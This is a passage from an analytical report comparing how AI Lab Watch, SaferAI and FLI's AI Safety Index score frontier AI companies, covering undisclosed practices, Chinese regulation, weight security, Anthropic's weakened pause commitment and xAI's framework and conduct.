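AI Lab Watch's order depends on the weights. Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI came mostly from research and planning, while OpenAI scored higher on risk assessment, misuse prevention and sharing risk information. The table below leaves out research, planning or both, and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 100%.

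| Categories counted | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 21.0% | 17.4% |
| Without research | 15.3% | 14.2% |
| Without planning | 20.7% | 18.5% |
| Without research or planning | 14.5% | 15.3% |

The last row is each company's total score minus the points it earned in the two categories, divided by the 80% of the weight that remains. For Google DeepMind, this is (21.0 − 7.8 − 1.6) / 0.8 = 14.5. OpenAI got no points for planning, so its figure is (17.4 − 5.2) / 0.8 = 15.3. Google DeepMind stays ahead if only one of the categories is dropped, whichever it is. With both dropped, OpenAI leads by so little that rounding in the published category scores could matter, so it is safer to call the companies level.

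Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what each rating covers. SaferAI doesn't count research at all, and the Index counts it as part of one of its six domains. The Index also rewards things for which AI Lab Watch had no category. Hardin reported that sharing information for the Index had helped OpenAI overtake Google DeepMind in July 2025. But in the same edition, FLI's panel gave Google DeepMind a D- and OpenAI an F on existential safety, the domain that covers long-term plans and safety research. AI Lab Watch also scored Google DeepMind higher on planning, with 26% to OpenAI's zero.

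The raters also measured the frameworks differently. FLI's panel put OpenAI's framework only 0.10 grade points ahead in December 2025, while SaferAI put it 13 percentage points ahead.

Choosing between OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore depends heavily on how much credit a company deserves for research. Published research can make every company's models safer. But it doesn't show that the company that published it will hold back a dangerous model of its own, so readers who care mainly about that have good reason to give research less weight.

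## Companies that publish little: how the ratings score silence

The raters disagree about the frameworks that Google DeepMind and Meta published, but four of the nine companies in the July 2026 Index (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) have published none. DeepSeek got an F from FLI's panel and 1% from AI Lab Watch, and SaferAI doesn't rate it.

A rater who finds nothing about a practice can score it zero, leave it out of the total or ask the company. Suppose a company scores 60% on two indicators and has published nothing on a third indicator of equal weight. Scoring the third as zero lowers the average to 40%. Leaving it out keeps the average at 60%, which in effect assumes that the hidden practice is as good as the visible ones. Companies could then raise their scores by hiding whatever they do badly. Asking the company avoids the guesswork, but only if it answers truthfully.

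Scoring silence as zero is fair when a careful company would have little reason to keep quiet. Publishing a whistleblowing policy has almost no downside, so a rater who can't find one may reasonably suspect that the company has no policy or a poor one. That suspicion is much less justified for information that careful companies keep secret, such as details of their defences against hackers.

### Companies without a framework

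Stelling and colleagues score a framework 0% on any practice it doesn't mention. They defend this by saying that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly. They accept that detailed promises can expose a company to legal liability, but they see that exposure as part of the accountability that frameworks should provide.

Stelling and colleagues apply this rule only to companies that have a framework. Six companies, including Mistral and Z.ai, promised at the Seoul summit to publish one but had not done so when the paper was written. Alibaba and DeepSeek never made the promise. None of these eight companies has a score.

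The omission benefits the companies that broke their promise. Cohere published a framework and came last with 8%, while Mistral published nothing and received no score. If SaferAI had counted the six omitted companies as zeros, the median would have fallen from 18% to 13.5%, and Cohere would have come twelfth out of eighteen. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of what frameworks contain, but readers may take the results as a ranking of the industry.

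FLI's panel grades all nine companies, whether or not they have a framework.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | D- |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | not included | F (0.33) | F |

According to the Future of Life Institute, the panel gave companies without a framework a little credit for signing safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed these commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". The panel also gave Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for having dedicated safety teams. These teams probably explain why the two companies did better, since Alibaba got a D- without signing the Seoul pledge, while Mistral signed it and got an F.

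Credit for signing the Seoul pledge is hard to justify when the company promised to publish a framework and then didn't. The pledge is also an indicator under information sharing, so one signature can earn credit in two domains. The amounts are small, though, as a D- for frameworks adds less than 0.2 points to a company's total.

The reviewers knew of no reported retaliation against whistleblowers at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others thought the absence of incidents worth noting.

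The reviewers who found little to evaluate have the better argument, because a company can have a clean record even when its staff are afraid to talk. FLI's grading sheet cites a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval, so an outsider would be unlikely to hear about a problem there. The clean records don't seem to have helped much. All three companies got an F for governance, while Alibaba got a D- even though reviewers cited a documented case of retaliation against a whistleblower.

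### What companies tell FLI when it asks

FLI's survey has 16 questions on whistleblowing, 6 on outside testing before release, 3 on the use of new models inside the company, and 9 on safety practices, frameworks and teams. These add up to 34, although FLI also gives the total as 35. Companies can skip questions. FLI publishes the answers and asks companies not to include anything confidential, so the survey can reveal what a company hadn't bothered to publish but not what it wants to keep secret.

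| Company | Answered for December 2025? | Answered for July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Z.ai | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | No | No |
| Mistral | Not in the Index | No |

FLI's press release for the December edition, Cumming (2025), *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called the five responses a win for transparency and said that five leading companies had taken part for the first time. It can't have been the first time for all five, because FLI later described July 2026 as xAI's first failure to respond since the first edition. Cumming may have meant that no earlier edition had received responses from five companies.

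Like the superintelligence endorsement, answering the survey is itself an indicator and can raise a company's total by up to 0.07 points if reviewers weight indicators equally. The indirect effect could be larger, because a company that does not respond leaves reviewers without its answers on whistleblowing and testing.

Meta started answering the survey in July 2026 and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI stopped and fell from fourth to seventh. Meta's total rose by 0.22 points and xAI's fell by 0.52, so the survey indicator alone can't explain either change. Meta had also run more tests on its models, and nobody outside the panel can tell how much its survey answers helped its score.

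FLI can't verify most of the answers, but some are still good evidence. OpenAI said it has no written policy requiring it to tell any outside body when a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. Z.ai said it hadn't commissioned outside testing before release. Neither company had an obvious reason to invent an answer that made it look bad. Outsiders can also check some of the favourable answers. OpenAI named its testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and described what they tested, so any of the testers could contradict a false claim.

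A favourable answer with no supporting detail deserves much less trust. FLI asked companies whether they had released the same version of their latest model that they had tested. Google DeepMind answered that it had modified the model further but had described all the changes in the model's documentation. But in a comment, it called the changes "very minor" and said that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't mention them. It pointed instead to a fuller report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro. FLI's grading sheet includes the favourable answer without the comment, though reviewers also received the full survey.

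FLI's published survey results also list this answer about Gemini under OpenAI's name, evidently by mistake. According to the grading sheet, OpenAI released the version it had tested.

The survey is still worth having, because a weak answer is better than none and critics can check the published ones. FLI already highlights survey answers in its grading sheets. It should also compare them with the companies' own documents before the panel starts grading, which would have caught both problems without access to company secrets.

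### Chinese companies and Chinese law

American companies often explain their safety practices in public, voluntary policies. Chinese companies may rely more on government rules and publish less about their practices. Reviewers who expect voluntary policies could underrate Chinese companies, so the Future of Life Institute includes a briefing on Chinese law in its grading sheets.

The briefing distinguishes binding laws from voluntary standards and drafts. Companies that break national laws can face fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Voluntary standards carry no penalties of their own, but regulators use some of them to judge whether a company has complied with binding rules. FLI doesn't tell reviewers how much credit to give for any of these. It says it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises or to follow draft laws and standards that aren't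 yet in force.

The extra context matters most where China has strict rules. In the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers had commended Chinese companies for practices required by law, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents.

But the briefing does little to explain the lack of published tests for catastrophic risks. According to FLI, China has no binding national rules that explicitly address such risks from the most capable models. Shenzhen requires companies to assess high-risk AI applications in advance, but its regulation doesn't apply to the models from Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba. A draft standard from Shanghai lists self-replication and help with bioweapons as dangerous capabilities, but it requires evaluation only for cyberattacks. Chinese companies therefore can't point to a legal process that replaces the tests their American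 rivals publish. Z.ai and Alibaba both got a C- for current harms and an F for risk assessment, which fits this pattern.

FLI also wrote in July 2026 that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected their regulatory environment, not their own leadership on safety. It recommended that the companies do more research of their own instead of deferring entirely to the government.

A rating should count legally required measures as a company's own practice only if that suits the rating's purpose. A label on a fake video helps viewers whether the company added it voluntarily or because the law required it, so a rating of how safe a company's products are today should count the label. But if readers want to know how the company will behave when no law applies, compliance is much weaker evidence. FLI's grades combine these two purposes, so a C- for current harms might be due to good law or to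 the company's own care.

If FLI's reviewers discount legal duties, they should discount them for Western companies too. An American company would then deserve less credit for publishing a framework that California requires. Reviewers should also look for evidence that a company complies, since having a law doesn't show that anyone follows it. And they should recognise work that goes beyond compliance. Alibaba, for example, helped draft China's binding standard on labelling AI-generated content, and DeepSeek helped draft a voluntary security standard, although that standard doesn't mention the most extreme risks.

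Mistral has less of an excuse, because it signed a public pledge to publish a framework and didn't publish one. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said that warnings about extreme AI risks are often "distraction tactics" and has argued that there is little scientific evidence for such risks, including the risk that language models could help people make bioweapons. Mistral's silence therefore probably reflects its leaders' views, and the company seems unlikely to be doing much unpublished work on these risks. That makes its F for risk assessment easier to defend than DeepSeek's.

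### How each rater scores the protection of model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Companies have good reasons to keep their defences secret, so missing information about weight security is the hardest for a rater to score.

Security specialists use a scale from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, explains that Security Level 1 stops amateurs, while Level 3 is for threats such as criminal syndicates or insiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines Level 5 as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions. The FAR.AI speaker says the companies' actual levels aren't public.

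AI Lab Watch described its security category, worth 12% of the total, in almost the same words as the definition of Level 5. Google DeepMind scored 5%, Anthropic 3% and everyone else zero. In the comments on his launch post, Stein-Perlman said he shared a reader's impression that Google had better security than OpenAI and Anthropic. Another commenter said Google uses physical security keys for logging in, which some other places don't do reliably. Stein-Perlman asked readers for criteria that would capture Google's strengths.

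Security measures that companies kept secret could have changed the order at the top of his scorecard. Google DeepMind earned only 0.6 of the 12 points available for security. Full marks would have raised its total from 21.0% to 32.4%, above Anthropic's 27.5%, and about 60% of the points would have been enough for first place. Meta would have stayed behind Anthropic even with full marks for security, which would have raised its total to only about 17%.

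The low scores may well have been accurate anyway. Stein-Perlman asked whether companies were preparing for extreme security, which would be very expensive and would slow down their research. A company would struggle to hide such a large project, so a lack of public evidence suggests that it wasn't preparing. The same lack of evidence would mean far less for ordinary security, which costs much less.

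FLI leaves out spending on securing model weights because companies rarely disclose it, and looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This is a poor substitute, because testing a model's ability to hack other computers doesn't show how well the developer's own are protected. The Index does cover security in its frameworks domain, where reviewers credited Google DeepMind for using RAND's security levels.

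SaferAI scores the security measures that companies describe in their frameworks. Microsoft scores 49%, behind Amazon. Anthropic and OpenAI score 40% each, Meta scores 10%, and Naver and xAI score zero.

| Rater | Strong but secret security | Weak and secret security | Weak security described at length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | Loses almost all 12 points | Loses almost all 12 points | May gain a little |
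| AI Safety Index | No direct effect | No direct effect | May improve the framework grade |
| SaferAI | Scores near zero for security measures | Scores near zero for security measures | Can score well |

None of the three ratings can distinguish strong security from weak if a company keeps it secret. FLI's approach is the fairest to a careful company that says nothing, but it also lets a careless one escape penalty. AI Lab Watch's approach is harsh on the careful company, but it at least makes clear that no company has shown it can stop the most capable hackers. SaferAI's approach has the added risk that a company can gain points by describing weak defences at length.

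Companies can still earn credit from SaferAI without helping thieves if they publish the level of security they aim for and keep their methods secret. G42 scored 90% on this criterion for saying, among other things, that even state-sponsored attackers should be highly unlikely to obtain its model weights. An attacker learns almost nothing from that statement. OpenAI scored 10% because it didn't say what level of security would be enough.

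Companies can also let outsiders check their defences, which SaferAI accepts in place of a published description. Only Anthropic and OpenAI mention such a check in their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues give each 25% for it. A company that neither sets a public target nor allows an outside check deserves a low score for accountability, though its weights may still be very hard to steal.

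## Anthropic's rewritten safety policy: how the ratings treat a weakened promise

Anthropic has twice, in October 2024 and February 2026, rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in ways that critics called a retreat. SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score after the first rewrite. After the second, Anthropic's framework grade in FLI's Index rose, even though the company had dropped its pause commitment.

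### The October 2024 rewrite

Anthropic described its September 2023 policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept that commitment but introduced what the company called a more flexible and nuanced approach.

According to the policy's changelog, flexibility meant that Anthropic no longer specified in advance the tests that would show whether a model was becoming dangerous. Instead, its staff had to make a case, from whatever evidence they thought relevant, that the model was still far enough from a threshold. The first version of the policy also automatically required stronger safeguards if a model became able to copy itself and survive without human help. The second required more testing and faster preparation instead, because Anthropic no longer thought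 that a model at that level needed the stronger safeguards. But the rewrite also tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development.

SaferAI objected that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions, so outsiders had to trust the company's judgement. It reportedly cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of five.

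Anthropic argued that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious. This is a fair point about testing, since a test written in 2023 may be a poor measure of a model built two years later. But SaferAI was right to lower a score for accountability. If a company chooses its evidence after seeing how the model performs, outsiders cannot tell whether any result would have led it to a different conclusion. Anthropic could have answered most of the objection by publishing its tests for each model before running them.

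The same rewrite widened an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the clause's history. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would also have to press the US government to act.

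This probably mattered more than the loss of precision. Anthropic is far more likely to face an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards than a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, so from October 2024 its promise to pause depended largely on what its competitors did.

### What version 3.0 took out

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It no longer contains the general commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Instead, Anthropic lists three situations and what it would do in each. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

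| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
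| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The list leaves out the case in which competitors are close behind and at least one is careless. In that case Anthropic doesn't promise to delay anything. Yet the company gives this case as its reason for rewriting the policy, and considers it likely enough to prepare for.

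Anthropic also withdrew some promises about future safeguards. It had committed that, once its models became capable enough, it would protect them with security roughly equal to RAND's Level 4, which is meant to stop states from stealing a model. Version 3.0 only recommends this level for the industry as a whole. The old policy also set a threshold at which Anthropic would have to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level: when a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Version 3.0 drops this threshold and keeps only the higher one, for a model that could compress two years of progress into one.

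The existing protections, which Anthropic calls ASL-3, remain in place. They include controls against theft and filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons. Williams and Freund stress that the company weakened only its promises about what it would do later.

### What it put in

Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The first addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. For example, the company plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic describes the goals as "not hard commitments" but promises to report publicly on whether it meets them.

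The second is a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, it covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve the report if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

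Anthropic also intends to have outsiders review these reports. Reviewers would see a nearly complete version and could publish their disagreements. But the policy requires a review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders decide whether a report meets those conditions, so Williams and Freund warn that the company will effectively be "grading its own homework" in the meantime.

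### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise?

Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful company stops development while the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. A second argument is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

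Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments. Many people thought the company was binding itself, and he concedes that it had been easy to get that impression. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, describes the old policy in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* as a pledge to stop building AI tools if Anthropic couldn't control them and ensure they were safe.

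The criticism centres on the impression that the pause was binding, which Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical post about the change, examines how far the company broke its promises and how far it had benefited from people who relied on them. Williams and Freund also see a practical reason for keeping the promise, because breaking it would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, whereas a Risk Report that admits to unacceptable risk but justifies releasing the model anyway won't cause the same reaction.

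They still came to view the change more favourably than they had at first. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly and added other measures. They prefer the last option because they think being honest is better than keeping a commitment the company won't follow. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

Their case for honesty is convincing, but it doesn't justify everything in the rewrite. Anthropic could have been honest about the pause and still made more promises that don't depend on its competitors. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap's goals, and board approval before Anthropic releases models above a certain capability. They also think the company should campaign harder for regulation, since its own argument implies that only common rules can solve the problem.

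### What SaferAI and AI Lab Watch would have registered

Under SaferAI's detailed scores for version 2.2, losing all credit for the pause commitment would lower Anthropic's total of 34% by at most 1.6 points. The criterion for a clear policy to halt development accounts for about 3.3% of the total, and no company scored above 50% on it. Anthropic could recover nearly all of the loss by defining its risk tolerance better in words, which would add 1.5 points if its score on that criterion rose from 25% to 90%.

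The vaguer plans for future safeguards would probably have lowered Anthropic's scores on other criteria. But when a rating adds up 65 criteria, the total will change little if a company drops a central promise and writes more about other things.

AI Lab Watch had stopped by then, but it probably wouldn't have recorded much of a change either, since its list of promises didn't affect the scores. Anthropic had earned only 3% of the 12 points for extreme security, so it could have lost at most 0.4 points by giving up its future security standard. It might even have gained points, because AI Lab Watch gave credit for preparing and the new roadmap includes ambitious security research.

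### Why Anthropic's grade in the Index rose

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) covered the new policy in its Index and, in July 2026, raised Anthropic's framework grade from C+ to B-. FLI's grading sheet for existential safety contains the fullest account of the abandoned pause, and Anthropic's grade in that domain also rose, from D to D+.

The written comments were much harsher. In its summary, FLI says "reviewers" thought the leading companies' retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and Axios reported this as the panel's view. But in its detailed findings on frameworks, FLI attributes the remark to one reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic. A higher grade is easier to explain if only one of the seven panelists was this critical.

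The improvement may also have been tiny. In December, Anthropic's framework score was above OpenAI's 2.55 but below the 2.7 needed for a B-. In July it was at least 2.7 but below 3.0, so the rise could have been from about 0.01 to just over 0.4 points.

The reviewer who objected could have given a severe grade that averaging hid. Two of December's eight reviewers had also left and one new one had joined, which could have raised the average even if nobody changed their mind. For example, if four people had graded Anthropic's framework B, B, C+ and C in December, the average would have been (3.0 + 3.0 + 2.3 + 2.0) / 4 = 2.58, a C+. If the person who gave the C then left, the other three grades would average 2.77, a B-.

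Nobody outside FLI can check either explanation without the individual grades. But a generally more lenient panel is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the framework grades of Google DeepMind and xAI fell in the same edition.

There is better evidence that the reviewers had more to grade. FLI stopped collecting evidence for the December edition on 8 November 2025, before Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework. In July the panel graded that document together with version 3.2 of the RSP. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which the RSP doesn't. It also defines large-scale harm as more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage, essentially the figures in California's SB 53. Anthropic wrote the framework to meet its legal obligations, so the law may explain part of the company's higher grade.

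Reviewers also praised the level of detail in Anthropic's framework and its arrangements for outside review. In its grading sheet, FLI calls the yearly outside check on whether Anthropic follows its procedures a positive change, but Anthropic had already promised one in version 2.2. The outside review of Risk Reports is new, but is required only in narrow circumstances.

FLI's grading scale probably also contributed. A framework earns a B if it is robust, covers the main risks and has defined thresholds and oversight, with only minor gaps. It earns a C if it is basic and lacks clear thresholds or governance details. The scale includes no instruction to compare a framework with the previous version or to consider how firmly it binds the company, so a reviewer who followed the scale could deplore the retreat and still give a B-.

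Based on the published record, the most likely explanation is that the panel graded a larger and more detailed set of documents on a scale that gives higher scores for coverage and detail.

### The same pattern at other companies

Anthropic isn't the only company whose grade rose after it weakened a promise to stop. The table shows each company's framework grade in the editions of the Index just before and just after its change.

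| Company | What changed | Grade before | Grade after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025: may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | D+ or lower | C |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025: drops its last reference to putting development on hold | D+ | C+ |
| Anthropic | February 2026: drops its general pause commitment | C+ | B- |
| Meta | April 2026: replaces "Stop" at its highest threshold with "Develop with Mitigations" | D+ | C- |

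The weaker promises didn't cause these rises. All four companies added other material to their frameworks, and FLI changed its indicators or scoring method between some of the editions. But dropping a pause commitment wasn't enough to lower any of the four companies' grades in the next edition. Google DeepMind's grade fell in July 2026, ten months after it changed its framework, when reviewers criticised it for abandoning the pause commitment.

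OpenAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks before Anthropic's retreat in 2026, which also casts doubt on the claim that the retreat undermined everyone else's. Only Meta changed its framework afterwards, six weeks later, and there is no evidence that it was copying Anthropic. If Anthropic set a bad example, it more likely did so in October 2024, when it widened its escape clause. OpenAI adopted a similar clause six months later.

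### Should raters penalise a withdrawn promise?

Two companies could have identical frameworks with no pause commitment, even though one of them used to have such a commitment and the other never did. A rater who grades only the current documents will score them equally, but a rater who penalises the withdrawal will give a lower score to the company that dropped its commitment.

That seems unfair, and it could discourage companies from making difficult promises. But if a rating ignores withdrawals, a company could get credit for a promise while it is easy to keep and drop it when it becomes hard, even though employees, customers and legislators may have relied on it.

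The size of the penalty for withdrawing a promise affects which companies have reason to make one. Suppose a company earns 5 points for a pause commitment before it has to decide whether to keep it, and loses points if it later withdraws it. With no penalty, even a company that is certain to withdraw gains by promising. With a penalty of 10 points, a company gains only if its chance of withdrawing is below 50%, because the expected loss is then less than 5 points. With a penalty of 50 points, the chance has to be below 10%. A modest penalty therefore mainly discourages promises that companies don't expect to keep, which aren't worth much anyway. A severe one would also discourage sincere companies that can't predict what their competitors will do.

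Ratings should also penalize a company less for openly withdrawing a promise than for secretly breaking it. Otherwise the company would do better to leave the promise in its framework and avoid admitting that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic says its old policy created this temptation.

Ratings may have little influence on what developers promise. The risk of a fine under SB 53 is a stronger reason to weaken a promise than the loss of a few points on a scorecard is to keep it.

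Anthropic's competitors had made similar promises. Companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral, agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The Index still gives credit for signing. If FLI wants to penalise Anthropic for going back on its promise to pause, it should hold the other signatories to the same pledge.

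The fairest approach would be to grade each framework as it stands and publish a separate record of the promises each company has made, weakened or dropped. Raters should also check the conditions attached to a promise when a company first makes it. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had let it lower its safeguards in response to competitors, so its pause commitment already deserved less credit than an unconditional one.

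## xAI's framework and its conduct: do the ratings reward paperwork?

One criticism of grading companies on their documents is that it rewards them for producing paperwork. A company can raise its score by hiring someone to describe possible disasters and promise tests, even if nobody has yet made a model safer. A company with careful engineers but no policy staff gets no credit for their care. Companies that know the criteria can also tailor their documents to them. If this criticism is right, a high score is mainly evidence of good drafting.

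### An earlier version of the charge

Stanford researchers faced much the same complaint in 2023, when they published the first Foundation Model Transparency Index. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, objected that the index gave too much weight to things that are "easy for companies to address on paper without making real change". GPT-4 scored 48%, although EleutherAI thought OpenAI had disclosed nothing significant about how it built the model. Releasing a model's weights and training data, which lets outsiders check a developer's claims, earned only 3 of the 100 points.

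EleutherAI called the index a mostly "pay-to-win game", because a company could win by hiring people to write something about every item on the checklist. EleutherAI also asked whether a gun company becomes more transparent by handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. The critics had a stake, since they had worked on an open model called BLOOM-Z, or belonged to institutions that had, and thought the index had scored it too low. But their point about GPT-4 doesn't depend on whether BLOOM-Z was scored fairly.

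The charge of rewarding paperwork is more serious for a safety rating than for a transparency index, because documents are direct evidence of how much a company discloses but only indirect evidence of how safe its practices are. The Stanford team calculated that a developer could reach 82% by copying what others already did, which EleutherAI saw as instructions for gaming the index. SaferAI's peer ceiling of 51% is the same kind of calculation. Stelling and colleagues write that closing the gap between the median and the ceiling could make the industry substantially safer, but only on the assumption that better frameworks go with lower risk, which the charge disputes.

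Companies don't seem to be getting high SaferAI scores just by spending money so far. NVIDIA and Microsoft could easily afford a team to write their frameworks, but they scored 16% and 18%. Money may still help. FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, told Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that the Index's top three might do well because they are "the richest companies who've been at this the longest", though he declined to speculate. Meta is also rich, but the Index gave it a D+.

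### What xAI wrote and what it did

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 with specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July it released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share its evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, according to Stelling and colleagues, who cite AI Lab Watch for this. In August xAI published the final framework, without those thresholds.

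Going by these dates, only the draft was public when Grok 4 came out, so xAI could reply that it hadn't yet adopted anything in it. Companies also publish drafts in order to change them, and Stelling and colleagues don't say why xAI removed the thresholds. The order of events still looks bad, because a company sets a threshold so that crossing it forces a decision, and xAI dropped its thresholds within weeks of releasing a model that had crossed them.

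SaferAI's score for xAI rose the month Grok 4 came out, apparently mostly because xAI now had a framework to score. In the later paper, xAI scores 31% for risk modelling, second only to Meta, because only these two companies publish concrete scenarios or chains of events that could lead to harm. Whether xAI published a model card did not affect its marks.

xAI scored 16 points overall, of which 10.8 came from identifying and analysing the dangers and only 1.3 from safeguards.

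But SaferAI's graders found the lack of safeguards by reading the framework, and they gave xAI 5% for risk treatment, the lowest of the twelve companies. xAI's total score is also the lowest among the five leading American developers, and AI Lab Watch ranked it last in that group too. SaferAI's failure was to give xAI the same score as NVIDIA. Readers who know about Grok 4 have a specific reason to discount xAI's promises, and SaferAI's score doesn't take it into account.

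### xAI's fall in the Index

The Index covers conduct as well as documents, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the last two editions.

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D- |
| Current harms | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F |
| Information sharing | C (2.20) | D |
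| **Overall** | **D (1.17)** | **F (0.65)** |

The December result supports the charge that the ratings reward paperwork. xAI got an F for current harms, while the four companies ranked below it got a D or D+. Its C for information sharing helped keep it ahead of them. The only progress by xAI that the Future of Life Institute highlighted was formalizing and publishing its framework.

xAI had earlier gained points for supplying more paperwork, and much of its fall in July may have come from supplying less, even though the fall looks like a correction. A D covers scores from 1.0 to just under 1.3, so information sharing accounted for 0.15 to 0.20 of the 0.52 points that xAI lost, and governance accounted for 0.05 to 0.22. Both domains depend heavily on what a company tells people, and xAI had stopped answering FLI's survey.

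Reviewers also cited reports that people had used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material on a mass scale and to "nudify" real people, including minors. These reports describe a very clear failure of conduct, but xAI already had an F for current harms. An F covers scores from 0 to just under 0.7, so even a drop to zero would have lowered xAI's total by less than 0.12 points.

The panel did look at substance elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute reports that one reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including a lack of data on whether its models can do AI research. Reviewers also considered the thresholds in xAI's framework "effectively non-binding", because the company hadn't said who would make or oversee the decisions.

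### Looking past the document

In its July findings, the Future of Life Institute calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Yet by a rough count, 12 of the Index's 37 indicators give credit for a policy, a plan, a signature or a completed form. These are the four on safety frameworks, five on voluntary commitments and reporting, two on whistleblowing policies and one on existential safety strategy. If reviewers weighted indicators equally within each domain, these 12 would make up 37.5% of a company's total score.

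The panel can judge a company's conduct as well as its written policies, as Meta's case shows. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing: how open a company is about its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company treats people who speak up. Reviewers could weigh Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement against its reasonable policy, which a rater who read only the policy couldn't have done.

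The correction was limited, though. Meta's governance grade still rose from D to D+ between the two editions, perhaps because the company had answered FLI's survey for the first time. Two of the three whistleblowing indicators are about the policy, so a company can do well on most of them while treating its critics badly. The panel also knew about the non-disparagement agreement only because the dispute had become public, and a rater would not learn of an agreement that kept everyone silent.

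Evidence of what a company does in practice can also be paperwork. Stein-Perlman argued in 2025 that AI companies' evaluation reports mostly don't support their conclusions. A model often scores well on, for example, tests of biological knowledge, but the company concludes that it isn't dangerous, usually without explaining why the results show that. He also thought companies weren't trying hard enough to bring out their models' full abilities, so the tests could understate the danger. A rater who counts tests will credit a long report of this kind even if it establishes very little.

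Outside testing has a similar problem. Stelling and colleagues concede that they score whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good, so a company could earn marks for promising an audit and then choose auditors who lack expertise or independence. FLI's panel thought that the payments OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered their outside testers limited the testers' independence. Payment alone is weak grounds for suspicion, since companies also pay their financial auditors. It matters more whether the testers can publish bad results without the company's permission.

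### Can anyone hold a company to what it wrote?

Defenders of document-based ratings can reply that a written promise gives people something to check later, and the xAI case supports them. Critics could object to the missing model card partly because xAI had said it would share its results, and they could compare Grok 4 with a threshold because xAI had written one down.

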